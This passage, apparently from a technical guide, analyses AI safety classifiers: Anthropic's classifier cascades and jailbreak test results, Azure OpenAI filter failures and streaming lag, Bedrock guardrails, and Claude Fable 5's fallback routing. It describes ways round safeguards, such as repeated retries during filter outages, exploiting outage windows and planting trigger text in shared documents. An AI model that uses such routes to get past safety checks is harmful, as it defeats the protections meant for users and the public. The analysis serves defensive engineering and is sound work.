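In the first two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the expensive check costs $1 per thousand requests, running it on a million requests costs $1,000. With two stages, the cheap check costs $333 and the expensive check costs $100 for the 100,000 requests that reach it. The total is $433, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, the same share the paper reports.

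The single exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the whole system, but the two-stage design explains only part of this difference. Newer classifier models and more efficient software had already cut the compute for the more demanding check to a third. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the two-stage design, somewhat less than the 2.3 suggested by the rounded figures above.

Because the first stage then accounted for most of the compute, Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the protected model already computes while writing. If $\psi_t$ stands for those numbers at token $t$, the probe's score is $\sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$, a weighted sum converted to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Google's open Gemma models, where a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token and a small separate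 classifier about 8 billion.

The first stage costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the million requests cost about $55. That is roughly an eighth of $433, in line with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The saving depends on the traffic. In a product for research chemists, the probe might pass on half of all requests, and the million would then cost $500.

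Unlike two classifiers that can each block a request, a cascade misses a harmful exchange if either stage misses it, because the second stage sees only what the first flags. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 93.1%. The first stage therefore has to be oversensitive, which is tolerable because its false alarms only send exchanges to the second stage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to referring a request to a manager instead of turning the customer away.

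In the final design, when the probe passes a case to the second classifier, the decision uses a weighted sum of their scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the second classifier. In tests on past attacks, combining the two worked better than using either one alone.

### How much better the successor is

The following figures are from Cunningham and colleagues. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

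| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

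The saving in compute is large and well explained. The fall from 100 to 3.5 in the table is a better measure of it than Anthropic's figures for added compute, which are about 1% for the final system on Claude Opus 4 and 23.7% for the 2025 system. Those percentages are relative to different models, and the same check adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic implies in its summary. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of live queries that the new system flagged during a month-long trial. Anthropic's own version of the older design refused 0.073% of live traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate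 ones.

The evidence on jailbreaks favours the later classifiers but rests on very few events. If the exchange classifier were no better than separate classifiers, and every query had the same chance of success, a split at least as favourable as 13 to 2 would still occur about one time in four. For the final system, with its single serious jailbreak, the figure is about one in seven. Anthropic also changed the test conditions between versions, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the rewards and using the classifiers to guard different models. Testers have found jailbreaks for every version, including one that worked on all eight questions in a public trial of the first generation in February 2025.

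Anthropic has since put the newer system into use, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, published in June 2026. But the 0.05% refusal rate does not apply to every product that uses the system, because the rate depends on how broadly the company chooses to block requests. For Claude Fable 5, released that month, Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that it considered probably harmless. When Understanding AI asked "What is protein?", the question triggered the biology safeguard. Anthropic later reported that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but still triggered more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

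The published rates for these products use different units. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback to another model, while the 0.05% block rate is per query. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, a session of 100 queries would have a 4.9% chance of at least one block. The hundredfold gap between 5% and 0.05% could therefore come from the units, and we can't tell how much stricter Fable was without knowing how long the sessions were.

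### Outside the tests

The catch rates apply only to subjects the constitution forbids. The constitution permits questions about common medicines, so the chemical-weapons classifier is designed to let them through, and it would not help the pharmacy's assistant with a customer asking about an overdose. A builder who reads "95% blocked" needs to check which harms the figure covers.

Long conversations are another gap in the tests. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with other classifiers on past attacks, they limited each conversation to 20,000 tokens. That is barely more than the average input that Sharma and colleagues found on Claude.ai, so many real conversations were presumably longer. The trial on live traffic had no such limit, but it measured only how often the system flagged something, not how many harmful exchanges it missed.

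The test results also depend on the rest of the product acting on the classifier's flags. In one report from the 2025 test, the classifier correctly flagged the answers, but a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens, perhaps a hundred words, after each flag. The report therefore looked at first like a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues also found that faults in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole path from the user's request to the displayed answer.

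These were faults in Anthropic's own systems, but an outside developer's code can introduce others. If that code treats an empty answer as a glitch and automatically rewords and resends the request, each correct block gives the user several more attempts. In Anthropic's tests, the original block would still have counted as a success.

An error rate also doesn't cover traffic that never reaches the classifier. Anthropic's plan for its 2025 safeguards deliberately lets certain users work without the blocking. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an unintended gap on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. Anthropic acknowledged that an earlier risk report had not considered those platforms, and raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed that February from "very low" to "low".

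## Microsoft's Azure OpenAI filter: what happens when a check is late or down

A request can also go unchecked because the classifier is down or too slow. Azure OpenAI then returns the answer anyway with an error note attached, so the builder's code has to look for the note and decide whether to show the answer.

### What the filter checks

Azure's filter runs prompts and answers through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They rate the text as safe, low, medium or high in each category, and the filter blocks whatever reaches the builder's threshold, which is medium by default. Separate yes-or-no classifiers check prompts for jailbreak attempts and answers for known code or known text, such as song lyrics.

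The pharmacy customer's question, "How much of this painkiller is too much?", could be rated either safe or high under Microsoft's definitions. First-aid tips and accidental self-harm are safe, while a request for a method of suicide is high. A message that mentions thoughts of self-harm while asking for help is rated low, which passes at the default setting. The filter has little context to go on, because when it checks input for the four harms, it looks only at the user's latest message.

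Builders can easily set the threshold backwards. A threshold of "low" blocks low, medium and high content, so it blocks the most. *Content filtering*, a 2024 version of Microsoft's documentation, calls this the strictest configuration, but Microsoft's current overview labels the "low" threshold "least restrictive" and the "high" one "most restrictive". A builder who relied on those labels and chose "low" to reduce false positives would get more false positives.

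### What the application receives

Azure reports the outcome through an HTTP status code and several fields in the response. The pharmacy's code would have to distinguish at least these cases:

| What happened | HTTP status | Sign in the response | Text available to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter passed everything | 200 | finish_reason is "stop" or "length" | The answer |
| The filter blocked the prompt | 400 | Error code "content_filter" | None |
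| The filter blocked the answer | 200 | finish_reason is "content_filter" | Usually none, or the beginning if streamed |
| The filter did not run | 200 | Error code "content_filter_error" inside the filter results | The answer, unchecked |
| The request named filter settings that don't exist | 400 | Error code "InvalidContentFilterPolicy" | None |

An answer that the filter didn't check looks almost the same as one that passed. In Microsoft's example, it has status 200 and an ordinary finish_reason, and only the error object shows that anything went wrong. A dashboard that counts HTTP errors would therefore not show a filter outage, though it would count every correctly blocked prompt as an error.

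In 2024 Microsoft told builders to look for the error object in "content_filter_result", but the current documentation puts it in "content_filter_results". If the service changed along with the documentation, code that reads only the old field would treat unchecked answers as checked. The newer Responses API also reports blocked answers differently. *Responses API with MCP Tool attached to o3-deep-research is failed* (Muru S, 2026) describes a research task that ended with the status "incomplete" and a content filter as the reason. Code that reads only finish_reason would miss the block.

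It is safer for code to treat an answer as checked only if the filter's ratings are present than to assume that no error means no problem. Builders can get these ratings by turning on annotations, which list the severity found in each category even when the filter blocks nothing.

### A vaccine assistant blocked on questions about autism

An application can be unprepared for a block even when the block is clearly labelled. In May 2026 a developer described such a case on Microsoft's support forum (Rota (2026), in *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction in healthcare*). Rota's team had built a voice assistant that used official public-health documents to answer patients' questions about vaccines. It answered "Are vaccines safe?" and even "Do they contain poisons?" But when someone asked "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?", Azure returned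 a 400 error before the model wrote anything, and the application unexpectedly switched to its fallback.

This is one user's report, and no one from Microsoft confirmed the cause in the thread. Alex Burlachenko, a volunteer moderator, thought the filter was treating the wording as medical misinformation, but misinformation is not one of the four harm categories. The hate category does cover disability, so the classifier may have misclassified a question about autism as a slur on autistic people, but that is a guess. The full error for a blocked prompt normally lists a severity for each category, which would help identify the cause, but Rota posted only the error code and status.

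Rota had instructed the model in the system prompt to stay factual and refer people to health professionals. Those instructions couldn't shape the model's answer because the model never received the question. They probably didn't affect the filter's decision either, since it checks only the user's latest message for the four harms.

Burlachenko suggested detecting such questions in the application and rewording them in neutral clinical language before sending them to Azure. This could work for a short list of familiar questions about vaccines. A general program that softened every blunt question would be riskier, because it would also soften harmful ones, and Karne found that safety monitors rely heavily on blunt wording.

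People often ask whether vaccines cause autism, so the application might avoid the problem by keeping an approved answer as a fallback and playing it whenever the filter blocks that question. Rota doesn't describe the assistant's fallback. If it was a generic error message, a worried parent would have learned nothing and might have thought the assistant was evading the question. Retrying wouldn't help if the filter blocks the same wording each time, and Microsoft charges for evaluating a prompt even when the filter blocks it.

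### When the filter does not run

Microsoft says that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering", so Azure fails open. Microsoft tells builders to check for the error object but doesn't say what to do if they find it. Its documentation doesn't give the time limit or how often the filter exceeds it.

If the filter were unavailable for 0.1% of the 1,000,000 requests in the earlier invented product, 1,000 would go through unchecked. If the 100 harmful requests are spread evenly, an average of 0.1 of them would be among those 1,000. The working classifier misses five harmful requests per million, so the outage would add only about 2% to its misses. Failing closed would block all 1,000 requests, nearly all of them harmless, and so roughly double the number of harmless requests that the product blocks by mistake.

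The calculation that makes failing open look reasonable assumes that harmful requests and failures are unrelated. This could be wrong in two ways. First, users may exploit the failures. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of going unchecked, someone who sends the same forbidden request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it past the filter at least once. The model might still refuse, and a limit on messages would make repeated attempts harder. Second, long or unusual text might take longer to check and so go unchecked more often. Some jailbreaks are long and unusual, but Microsoft publishes nothing that would show whether this happens.

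Failures also tend to cluster. If the filter is unavailable for 0.1% of a 30-day month and all of that time falls in a single outage, nothing gets checked for 43 minutes, and anyone who notices can exploit the whole outage. A cluster is also easier to detect, provided that someone has set an alert on the error object. The alert should page an engineer if, for example, 50 answers go unchecked in two minutes, since a single unchecked answer may mean little.

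### Choosing to fail open or closed

A builder can reverse Azure's choice if the application doesn't stream answers, because the code can check for the error object before showing the answer to anyone. If it finds one, it can withhold the answer and show a fixed message, or send the answer to a second classifier. It could also repeat the request, which might work for a momentary fault but would add traffic and delay during a long outage.

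Whether to fail open or closed depends on availability, delay and the kind of harm. A furniture shop's chatbot can probably fail open, because the rare unchecked answer is unlikely to do much damage. The case for failing closed is stronger for a product that can give detailed help with dangerous chemistry. The pharmacy could fail closed too, but its fixed message should give the numbers of a poison line and a crisis line, and should not depend on any part of Azure.

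During a filter outage, a builder can't apply a separate rule to each type of harm, such as failing closed on self-harm and open on insults, because the filter is what identifies the type of harm. The builder can only choose by product, by feature or by what a simpler local check finds. A list of fixed text patterns could serve as an emergency check that works without the cloud provider, although Yang's results suggest that it would miss much of what its rules did not anticipate. A second classifier from the same provider might go down with the first. For example, builders might consider Azure AI Content Safety as a backup, but Azure's filter uses classification models from that service.

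The time limit is also part of the choice. If the code waits longer, it receives more late results and has to fail open or closed less often, but users whose checks are slow wait longer too. Microsoft estimates that each check normally adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. An extra second would hardly bother someone reading about painkillers, but it would be awkward in a telephone conversation.

Azure doesn't fail open on every fault. On 31 March 2026, a user began receiving 400 errors from every model, with a message that the filter policy was invalid (Khazraie Zamanpour, 2026, *Your request contains invalid content filter policy. Please provide a valid policy*). Creating new filter settings fixed the problem. The models may have been working normally, but Azure rejected every request because it did not recognise the settings. A reviewer therefore needs to ask separately about slow classifiers, unavailable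 classifiers and invalid settings.

In another fault reported that week, a deployment suddenly began answering even "hi" with an apology, although nobody had changed the code (Xinyu He, 2026, *GPT 5.4 in the deployment always responded with "I'm sorry"*). A Microsoft moderator traced the problem to the system that controls the filter settings and said that someone had set the severity threshold to high. This explanation is incomplete, because by the definitions above a high threshold should block the least. Xinyu He got the deployment working again by disabling its web search tool. Monitoring for a sudden rise in identical apologies would have revealed the fault. A count of HTTP errors would probably have missed it, because the apologies arrived as ordinary answers and looked like neither an outage nor a block.

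Builders should test in advance how their applications handle these failures. Microsoft suggests sending a prompt that exceeds the threshold to confirm that the filter is active, but this tests only a working filter. To simulate a failure, builders can feed the application a copy of the documented error and check what the user sees, since they can't switch off Microsoft's classifiers. This is also safer than a heavy load test. One developer's load test led Azure's automated monitoring to temporarily block the whole resource with a 403 error, according to a reply in the support thread *AzureOpenAI Error*.

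### Checking an answer while it streams

Failing closed is harder when the application streams its answers. By default, Azure holds back each chunk of text until it passes the check. In the asynchronous mode, Azure sends each word as the model generates it, and Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

A thousand characters is roughly 170 words, which is longer than many answers. The pharmacy's assistant could give a complete and dangerous reply about doses in half that length. For short answers, the asynchronous filter may therefore return its result only after the user has received the whole answer.

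Microsoft's sample of a stream that passed the filter shows how the verdicts lag behind the words. A user asks "What is color?", and the service sends an abridged sequence like this:

| Order | What Azure sends | Part the verdict covers | Fully checked up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verdict on the prompt: safe | The prompt | – |
| 2 | First words of the answer | – | – |
| 3 | Verdict: safe | Characters 44 to 198 | 44 |
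| 4 | More words, then finish_reason "stop" | – | – |
| 5 | Verdict: safe | Characters 44 to 571 | 506 |
| 6 | End of the stream | – | – |

The offsets count characters from the start of the prompt. The question has only 14 characters, so the first 44 presumably include formatting added by the service. The last column, which Azure calls check_offset, shows how far the text has been fully checked. After the first verdict, check_offset is still 44, so the "safe" rating for characters 44 to 198 is provisional. A later verdict can cover the same text again, as happens here.

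Code that stops reading the stream at "stop", the usual sign that an answer is finished, would miss the final filter result. Waiting for check_offset to reach the end of the answer wouldn't work either, because in this sample it only reaches 506, while the last filter result extends to 571. It is more reliable to treat the answer as provisional until the stream closes without a block.

In the sample of a blocked stream, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The prompt passes the filter and the words start to appear. Azure first rates characters 65 to 1,056 as safe in all four harm categories. In a second verdict on the same range, it finds protected text and ends the stream with finish_reason "content_filter". By then the user might have seen 991 characters of the song. An application that marked the range as cleared after the first verdict would have been wrong.

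The block also doesn't show which words caused it. Microsoft describes the start and end offsets as coarse, and here they span the entire answer so far, so the application has to remove all of it. Microsoft recommends that builders write code to do this, but the user may already have read or copied the text before it disappears from the screen. A voice assistant like Rota's can't take back what it has said aloud. Microsoft also warns that its Customer Copyright Commitment, which protects customers against some copyright claims, might not cover text that the filter flags retroactively.

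Neither sample shows the filter going down. Microsoft's example of content_filter_error is a request without streaming, and the documentation doesn't explain how an outage would appear in either streaming mode. A builder who wants to fail closed while streaming would have to hold back the text until the filter's result arrives, which removes the speed advantage of the asynchronous mode.

### The pull towards faster streaming

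In 2024 Microsoft offered the asynchronous mode only to customers it had approved to modify their filters. All customers can now use it, though whoever turns it on needs permission to change the filter settings. Microsoft recommends the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing, and recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

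Developers may first encounter the asynchronous filter as a way to fix slow software. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the AI SDK programming toolkit, addresses the complaint that Azure sends text slowly and in big chunks. It passes on users' advice to switch to the asynchronous filter, and an older version does so without mentioning that users may see harmful text. In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a 2024 thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer reported that the service "started responding in lightning speed" after the switch.

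The same AI SDK page offers a safer remedy for part of the problem. The application can display each chunk word by word after the filter has checked it. The first words still arrive late, but the text then appears smoothly.

Streaming can make the first text arrive much sooner. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a test of the company's guardrail software with 20 requests to GPT-4o. The first piece of text arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. But the streaming test used the default setting, "stream_first", which sends each chunk before checking it, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. The test therefore does not show how much of the gain would remain if the software checked each chunk first.

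### How Amazon's guardrails compare

Amazon offers a similar choice for its Bedrock service. By default, Bedrock Guardrails scans chunks of a streamed answer before the user sees them. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones once it finds a problem (Amazon's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*). Amazon warns that inappropriate text may appear in the meantime but, unlike Microsoft, gives no figure for how far the check may lag.

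Bedrock can also mask sensitive details, for example by replacing a customer's name with "{NAME}", but masking doesn't work in asynchronous mode. If a pharmacy relied on masking to keep patients' details out of answers, a developer who switched to asynchronous mode only to speed up the chat would remove that protection.

The two services also treat blocked text differently. AWS replaces it with a set message, according to *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, so the user is less likely to see an empty reply than when an application mishandles an Azure error. AWS also has a detect mode, which only records what the guardrail finds. AWS recommends this mode for evaluating a guardrail, but if a team forgot to switch it to blocking, the guardrail would run normally without blocking anything.

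AWS's explanation of the two streaming modes does not cover guardrail outages. A builder who moves from Azure to Bedrock should not assume that Bedrock fails open, as Azure does, or that it fails closed. The builder needs to ask AWS, and to write code that handles a missing guardrail result in either case.

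## Claude Fable 5: passing blocked requests to a weaker model

After blocking a request, a product can also pass it to a fallback model. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the fallback is a less capable Claude model, so the user gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of an error or a refusal.

### Why a weaker model may answer

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 has stricter safeguards because anyone can use it. Anthropic says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some very complex biology tasks and could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. Claude Opus 5, which now answers the blocked biology questions, can't help such a user as much. The classifiers therefore restrict access to Fable 5's extra ability in biology, while a question about toxins can still get an answer from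 Opus 5.

Having a fallback model also makes it reasonable to block more requests, because each mistaken block does less damage. Suppose that a legitimate user values an answer from the strong model at 10 points and one from the weak model at 8, and that a malicious user could do 1,000,000 points of harm with the strong model and 200,000 with the weak one. These numbers are invented. If $p$ is the probability that a request is malicious, switching to the weak model is better than answering with the strong one when

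$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{V_s - V_w}{H_s - H_w},$$

where $V$ stands for the value of an answer, $H$ for the harm, and the subscripts for the strong and weak models. Here the right-hand side is 2 divided by 800,000, so switching pays off once about one request in 400,000 of that kind is malicious. If the only alternative were a refusal, both weak-model terms would be zero and the threshold would be one in 100,000. Above about one in 25,000, even the weak model does more harm than good, and it is better to refuse outright. That is why the fallback model needs safeguards of its own, which Opus has.

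The argument fails if the weaker model is just as dangerous for the request in question. A case close to this came up three days after the launch, when the US government imposed export controls on both models and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic investigated and found that older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the one demonstration attack in the researchers' report. It then trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and sends the request to Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.8 has the same ability, so the switch makes little difference to the risk unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop the request.

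### Five refusal categories

When a classifier blocks a request and no other model answers, the response contains the stop reason "refusal" and a category. Anthropic now documents five categories. The table lists them with the fallback models for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The information on fallback models comes mostly from *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, an Anthropic help page for users of its apps.

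| Category | What it covers | Fallback model | Charged if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, exploits and other attack tools | Opus 4.8 | No |
| bio | Dangerous lab methods and much dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Some work on developing competing AI models | Opus 4.8 as of June 2026 | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning | None recommended | Yes |
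| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | Not stated | No |

The frontier_llm entry comes from an Anthropic announcement quoted on Willison's blog (2026). Anthropic had at first applied these limits without telling users.

The right fallback depends on the model that blocked the request as well as the subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could create significant risk, so it doesn't pass biology questions to another model. The newer Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology, so it passes dual-use questions to Opus 5.

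Blocked requests to extract Claude's hidden reasoning have no fallback model, presumably because another Claude model would have hidden reasoning to protect too. Anthropic doesn't give this reason, but it does tell builders to change the prompt instead of retrying. A builder's own system prompt can trigger this category if it tells the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before each answer, and the refusals would then affect every customer. Anthropic suggests asking instead for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result.

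Software should use the stop reason to decide whether a request was blocked, because the category can be empty. A separate explanation field is meant for display, and its wording can change.

These categories describe classifier blocks. When the model itself refuses, the response is ordinary text, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. But *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, the launch guide by Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), says both kinds of refusal return the stop reason "refusal", so builders should test how the model's own refusals arrive. Only a classifier block triggers the fallback, so if Fable 5 declines a question in its own words, the question isn't passed to another model.

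Logging software can also change the labels. A testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) records a final refusal by Claude as "content_filter", the same term Azure uses when its own filter blocks an answer. A reviewer comparing logs from several products needs to know which software wrote each label.

### On in the apps, off in the API

In Claude's apps, switching is on by default. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and the answer shows the name of the model that wrote it. If users turn switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model.

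On the API, which outside developers use to build their own products, switching is off until the developer sets it up. A developer who tries Fable 5 in Claude's app and then builds a product on the API without setting up switching will get refusals for questions that the app passed to a weaker model.

Builders have three ways to add the fallback:

- Server-side fallback retries the request within the same API call. It is still in beta and is not available on every cloud platform.
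- Middleware in Anthropic's software kits retries the request from the builder's own system and works on any platform.
- The builder can write the retry by hand, which gives full control.

At launch, server-side fallback could only pass requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and the builder had to name that model. On 24 July, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced a "default" setting, which picks the recommended model for each category. Builders can still choose up to three models themselves and list them in order. That suits a company that has tested a particular model for its product and doesn't want Anthropic to change the fallback without notice. The default setting saves maintenance, but Anthropic doesn't publish its routing for each model, so builders have to check the response to learn which model answered.

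The feature now extends beyond Fable 5. Its documentation covers Fable 5.1 and several Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, but not yet Fable 5.2, which was released on 9 November 2026. Claude Haiku 5.5 has no server-side fallback, so a builder who switches to it to save money has to move the retry into the application.

### From the block to the answer

Suppose a study app runs on Fable 5, with server-side fallback to Opus 5, and a student asks it how manufacturers make live vaccines. The question could plausibly trigger a block, because making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen.

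If the classifier blocks the question before Fable 5 writes anything, the API runs the same request on Opus 5. The response lists Opus 5 as its author and begins with a marker that identifies both models and the reason for the switch, followed by Opus 5's answer. If the app streams answers, the student waits a little longer for the first word because the failed attempt takes time.

Suppose Fable 5 has written two harmless paragraphs about immunity when the classifier blocks the third. If the app streams the answer, the student has already read those paragraphs. They stay on the screen, the API inserts the marker after them, and Opus 5 continues from there. If the app doesn't stream, the API leaves out the two paragraphs and Opus 5 answers without seeing them. The student can't tell that Fable 5 wrote anything, but its tokens still appear in the usage record and on the builder's bill.

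| | Blocked before any output | Blocked mid-answer, streamed | Blocked mid-answer, not streamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's text | None | Kept, and Opus 5 continues it | Left out, and Opus 5 starts again |
| Position of the marker | Start of the answer | Where the models change | Start of the answer |
| Model named when the response begins | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |

The middle column is easy to get wrong because the stream starts with Fable 5's name, and software that reads the name only there will attribute the whole answer to Fable 5. The correct name appears in the marker and in the usage record at the end of the stream.

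Bricken and colleagues originally wrote that the switch to the weaker model has no marker if it happens before any output in a stream. A week later, Anthropic's documentation described a marker in this case too, so code copied from the launch guide might not handle one.

A builder with no fallback set up should discard a blocked fragment, but server-side fallback keeps it as the beginning of the final answer. The student doesn't see the answer disappear, but Opus 5 can build on text that Fable 5 wrote. For example, Fable 5 might begin with an outline that Opus 5 could not have produced, and Opus 5 would then only need to fill it in. Anthropic publishes no test of whether this happens. A builder who is worried about it can turn streaming off, but the first words then take longer to appear.

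When the user asks the next question, the app also has to send back the conversation so far. It has to keep the marker exactly where it was, but remove Fable 5's hidden reasoning and any unfinished tool calls from before the switch. If the app removes the marker as an unknown item but leaves reasoning from both models in place, the API rejects the request.

### The rest of the conversation

After a switch, the API normally sends later questions in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. The blocked question is still in the conversation, so Fable 5's classifiers would probably block every later turn, and trying Fable 5 each time would waste time and money.

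The API stores the choice of model for about an hour. It keeps a fingerprint of the conversation so far and the name of the model that answered, but not the messages themselves. In June this worked only for requests without streaming, but it now works for streaming requests too. The API doesn't guarantee that it will keep using the stored choice. It may try Fable 5 again at any time, so the app has to handle a second block.

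One mistaken block can therefore affect many answers. If the student's vaccine question is the third of 40 in a conversation that lasts less than an hour, Opus 5 will usually answer the remaining 37 as well, even if they are about French grammar. The block rate would then be only one request in 40, even though the weaker model wrote 38 of the 40 answers.

These later answers carry no marker because no model declined anything on those turns. An app that tells users about a switch only when it sees a marker will show the notice only once. To keep the label accurate, the app has to check the usage record for every answer.

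The switch is easier to see in Claude's own apps, where the model menu stays on Opus afterward. Users can select Fable 5 again, but the same question may trigger another switch if it is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing it first.

Without a fallback model, the builder has to remove or reword the blocked question, or clear the conversation, before the user can continue. Anthropic's sample code for streaming refusals clears the whole conversation, which is simple but would force a student who has spent half an hour on an essay to restart the conversation.

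### Where the fallback goes missing

Developers must enable server-side fallback in every API request, since they can't turn it on for a whole account or session. Applications often create requests in more places than their developers remember. Bricken and colleagues give three examples: retry buttons, regenerate buttons, and the requests that continue a conversation after the model has used a tool.

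Leaving the fallback setting out of the code behind a retry button affects the users who most need the fallback. Suppose a user's question gets no answer because the fallback model is busy, and she presses "try again". If the retry request omits the setting, it goes to Fable 5 alone, which blocks it again. Anthropic also warns against using one shared on/off flag for the whole application, because the flag can go out of date unnoticed.

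A main agent may start sub-agents, which are separate model instances that each handle part of a job. The main agent's fallback setting doesn't carry over to calls made from inside a tool, so each sub-agent needs its own, and a developer may forget to add one. Even when every agent has the setting, only the agent that was blocked switches to the other model.

Suppose a company asks an agent to review a large program before release, and the agent gives each of five sub-agents one part. The sub-agent that checks the login system triggers the cyber classifier and switches to Opus 4.8, while the other four stay on Fable 5. The final report combines work by two models, and the weaker one has reviewed the part where security matters most. If that sub-agent had no fallback, it would return an empty answer with a success code. A main agent that doesn't check for this might treat the empty answer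 as a review that found no problems.

A block can also interrupt a tool call, which is a structured instruction such as "open this file" or "run this search". The software that carries out the instruction can't read a partial one, so the builder has to drop it. In June, Anthropic documented a further exception for tools that run on its own servers. If the block came after such a tool had run, the API returned a refusal instead of moving to the fallback model. The documentation no longer includes this warning, but it doesn't say that the behaviour has changed.

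Statistics are wrong when software records the model the builder requested instead of the one that answered. A team might conclude that customers dislike Fable 5 when the disappointing answers came from Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows how large the error can be. On a test for agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple average over all tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them.

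The effect was much larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Fable 5 fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A capable fallback model would be unlikely to cause such a drop, so many questions probably got no answer and counted as wrong. If so, roughly 40% went unanswered. The article points out that testing without the classifiers wouldn't solve the problem, because the score would be for a product that the public can't use.

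Finally, the user may have done nothing to cause the block. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, saved memory and search results. A student who asks for a summary of a long PDF could trigger the biology classifier with a page she hasn't read, and rewording her question would not help. To reduce confusion, an app could mention in its notice that an attached file or search result may have caused the block. In principle, someone could plant text that triggers a classifier in a shared document, so that everyone who opens it with Claude gets the weaker model.

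### When the fallback model is full

API customers have rate limits, which cap how much they can use each model in a given time. If the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached their limit for it, the API returns the original refusal without trying the fallback model.

Suppose a product needs 5,000 fallbacks in an hour, but its limit for the fallback model is 3,000 requests an hour. The API passes on 3,000 requests and returns 2,000 plain refusals. The split depends on when requests arrive rather than how risky they are, so a harmless question that arrives after the limit is reached gets no answer, even though a more doubtful one that arrived earlier is passed on.

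The refusal includes the name of a model to try directly, but this doesn't help if that model has just reached its limit. If all 2,000 users press retry at once, they add another 2,000 requests to the queue. The builder needs to request a higher limit in advance or prepare a message that explains the delay and suggests trying again later. Anthropic advises builders to make sure the limit is high enough for the number of refusals they expect.

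However, counting only refusals would underestimate the number of requests to the fallback model, because sticky routing also sends it the later questions in a conversation. If 1,000 conversations switch models after a block and each continues for another four questions, the fallback model can receive 5,000 requests, all of which count against its limit. Anthropic doesn't say what happens when one of the later questions exceeds that limit.

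Unlike Azure's filter, this arrangement fails closed when the fallback model is unavailable. That is safer for dangerous biology, but a product can suddenly stop answering a whole class of harmless questions. A surge in such questions is most likely when many people want to know the same thing, such as during a disease outbreak.

Ordinary monitoring would miss this because all 2,000 refusals arrive with a success code. Anthropic recommends recording every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, then raising an alarm when the two counts diverge. Sticky routing can keep this alarm from going off. Suppose 100 blocks lead to 60 fallback answers and 40 plain refusals, and the 60 conversations then produce 40 more answers from the fallback model. Both counts are 100, although 40 users got no answer. A more reliable measure is the number of responses that still end in "refusal" after any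 fallback has run.

The fallback doesn't run when Fable 5 is overloaded. The API returns the overload error unchanged, so a builder who wants to keep the product running through an outage has to write a separate rule.

### Who pays for a refusal

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic did not charge for requests blocked before any output. On 24 September 2026 it began charging again for those blocked for biology, AI development or reasoning extraction, at the normal rate of the model that ran the request. Requests blocked in the other two categories remain free. Blocked requests now count against the customer's rate limit, which they didn't in June.

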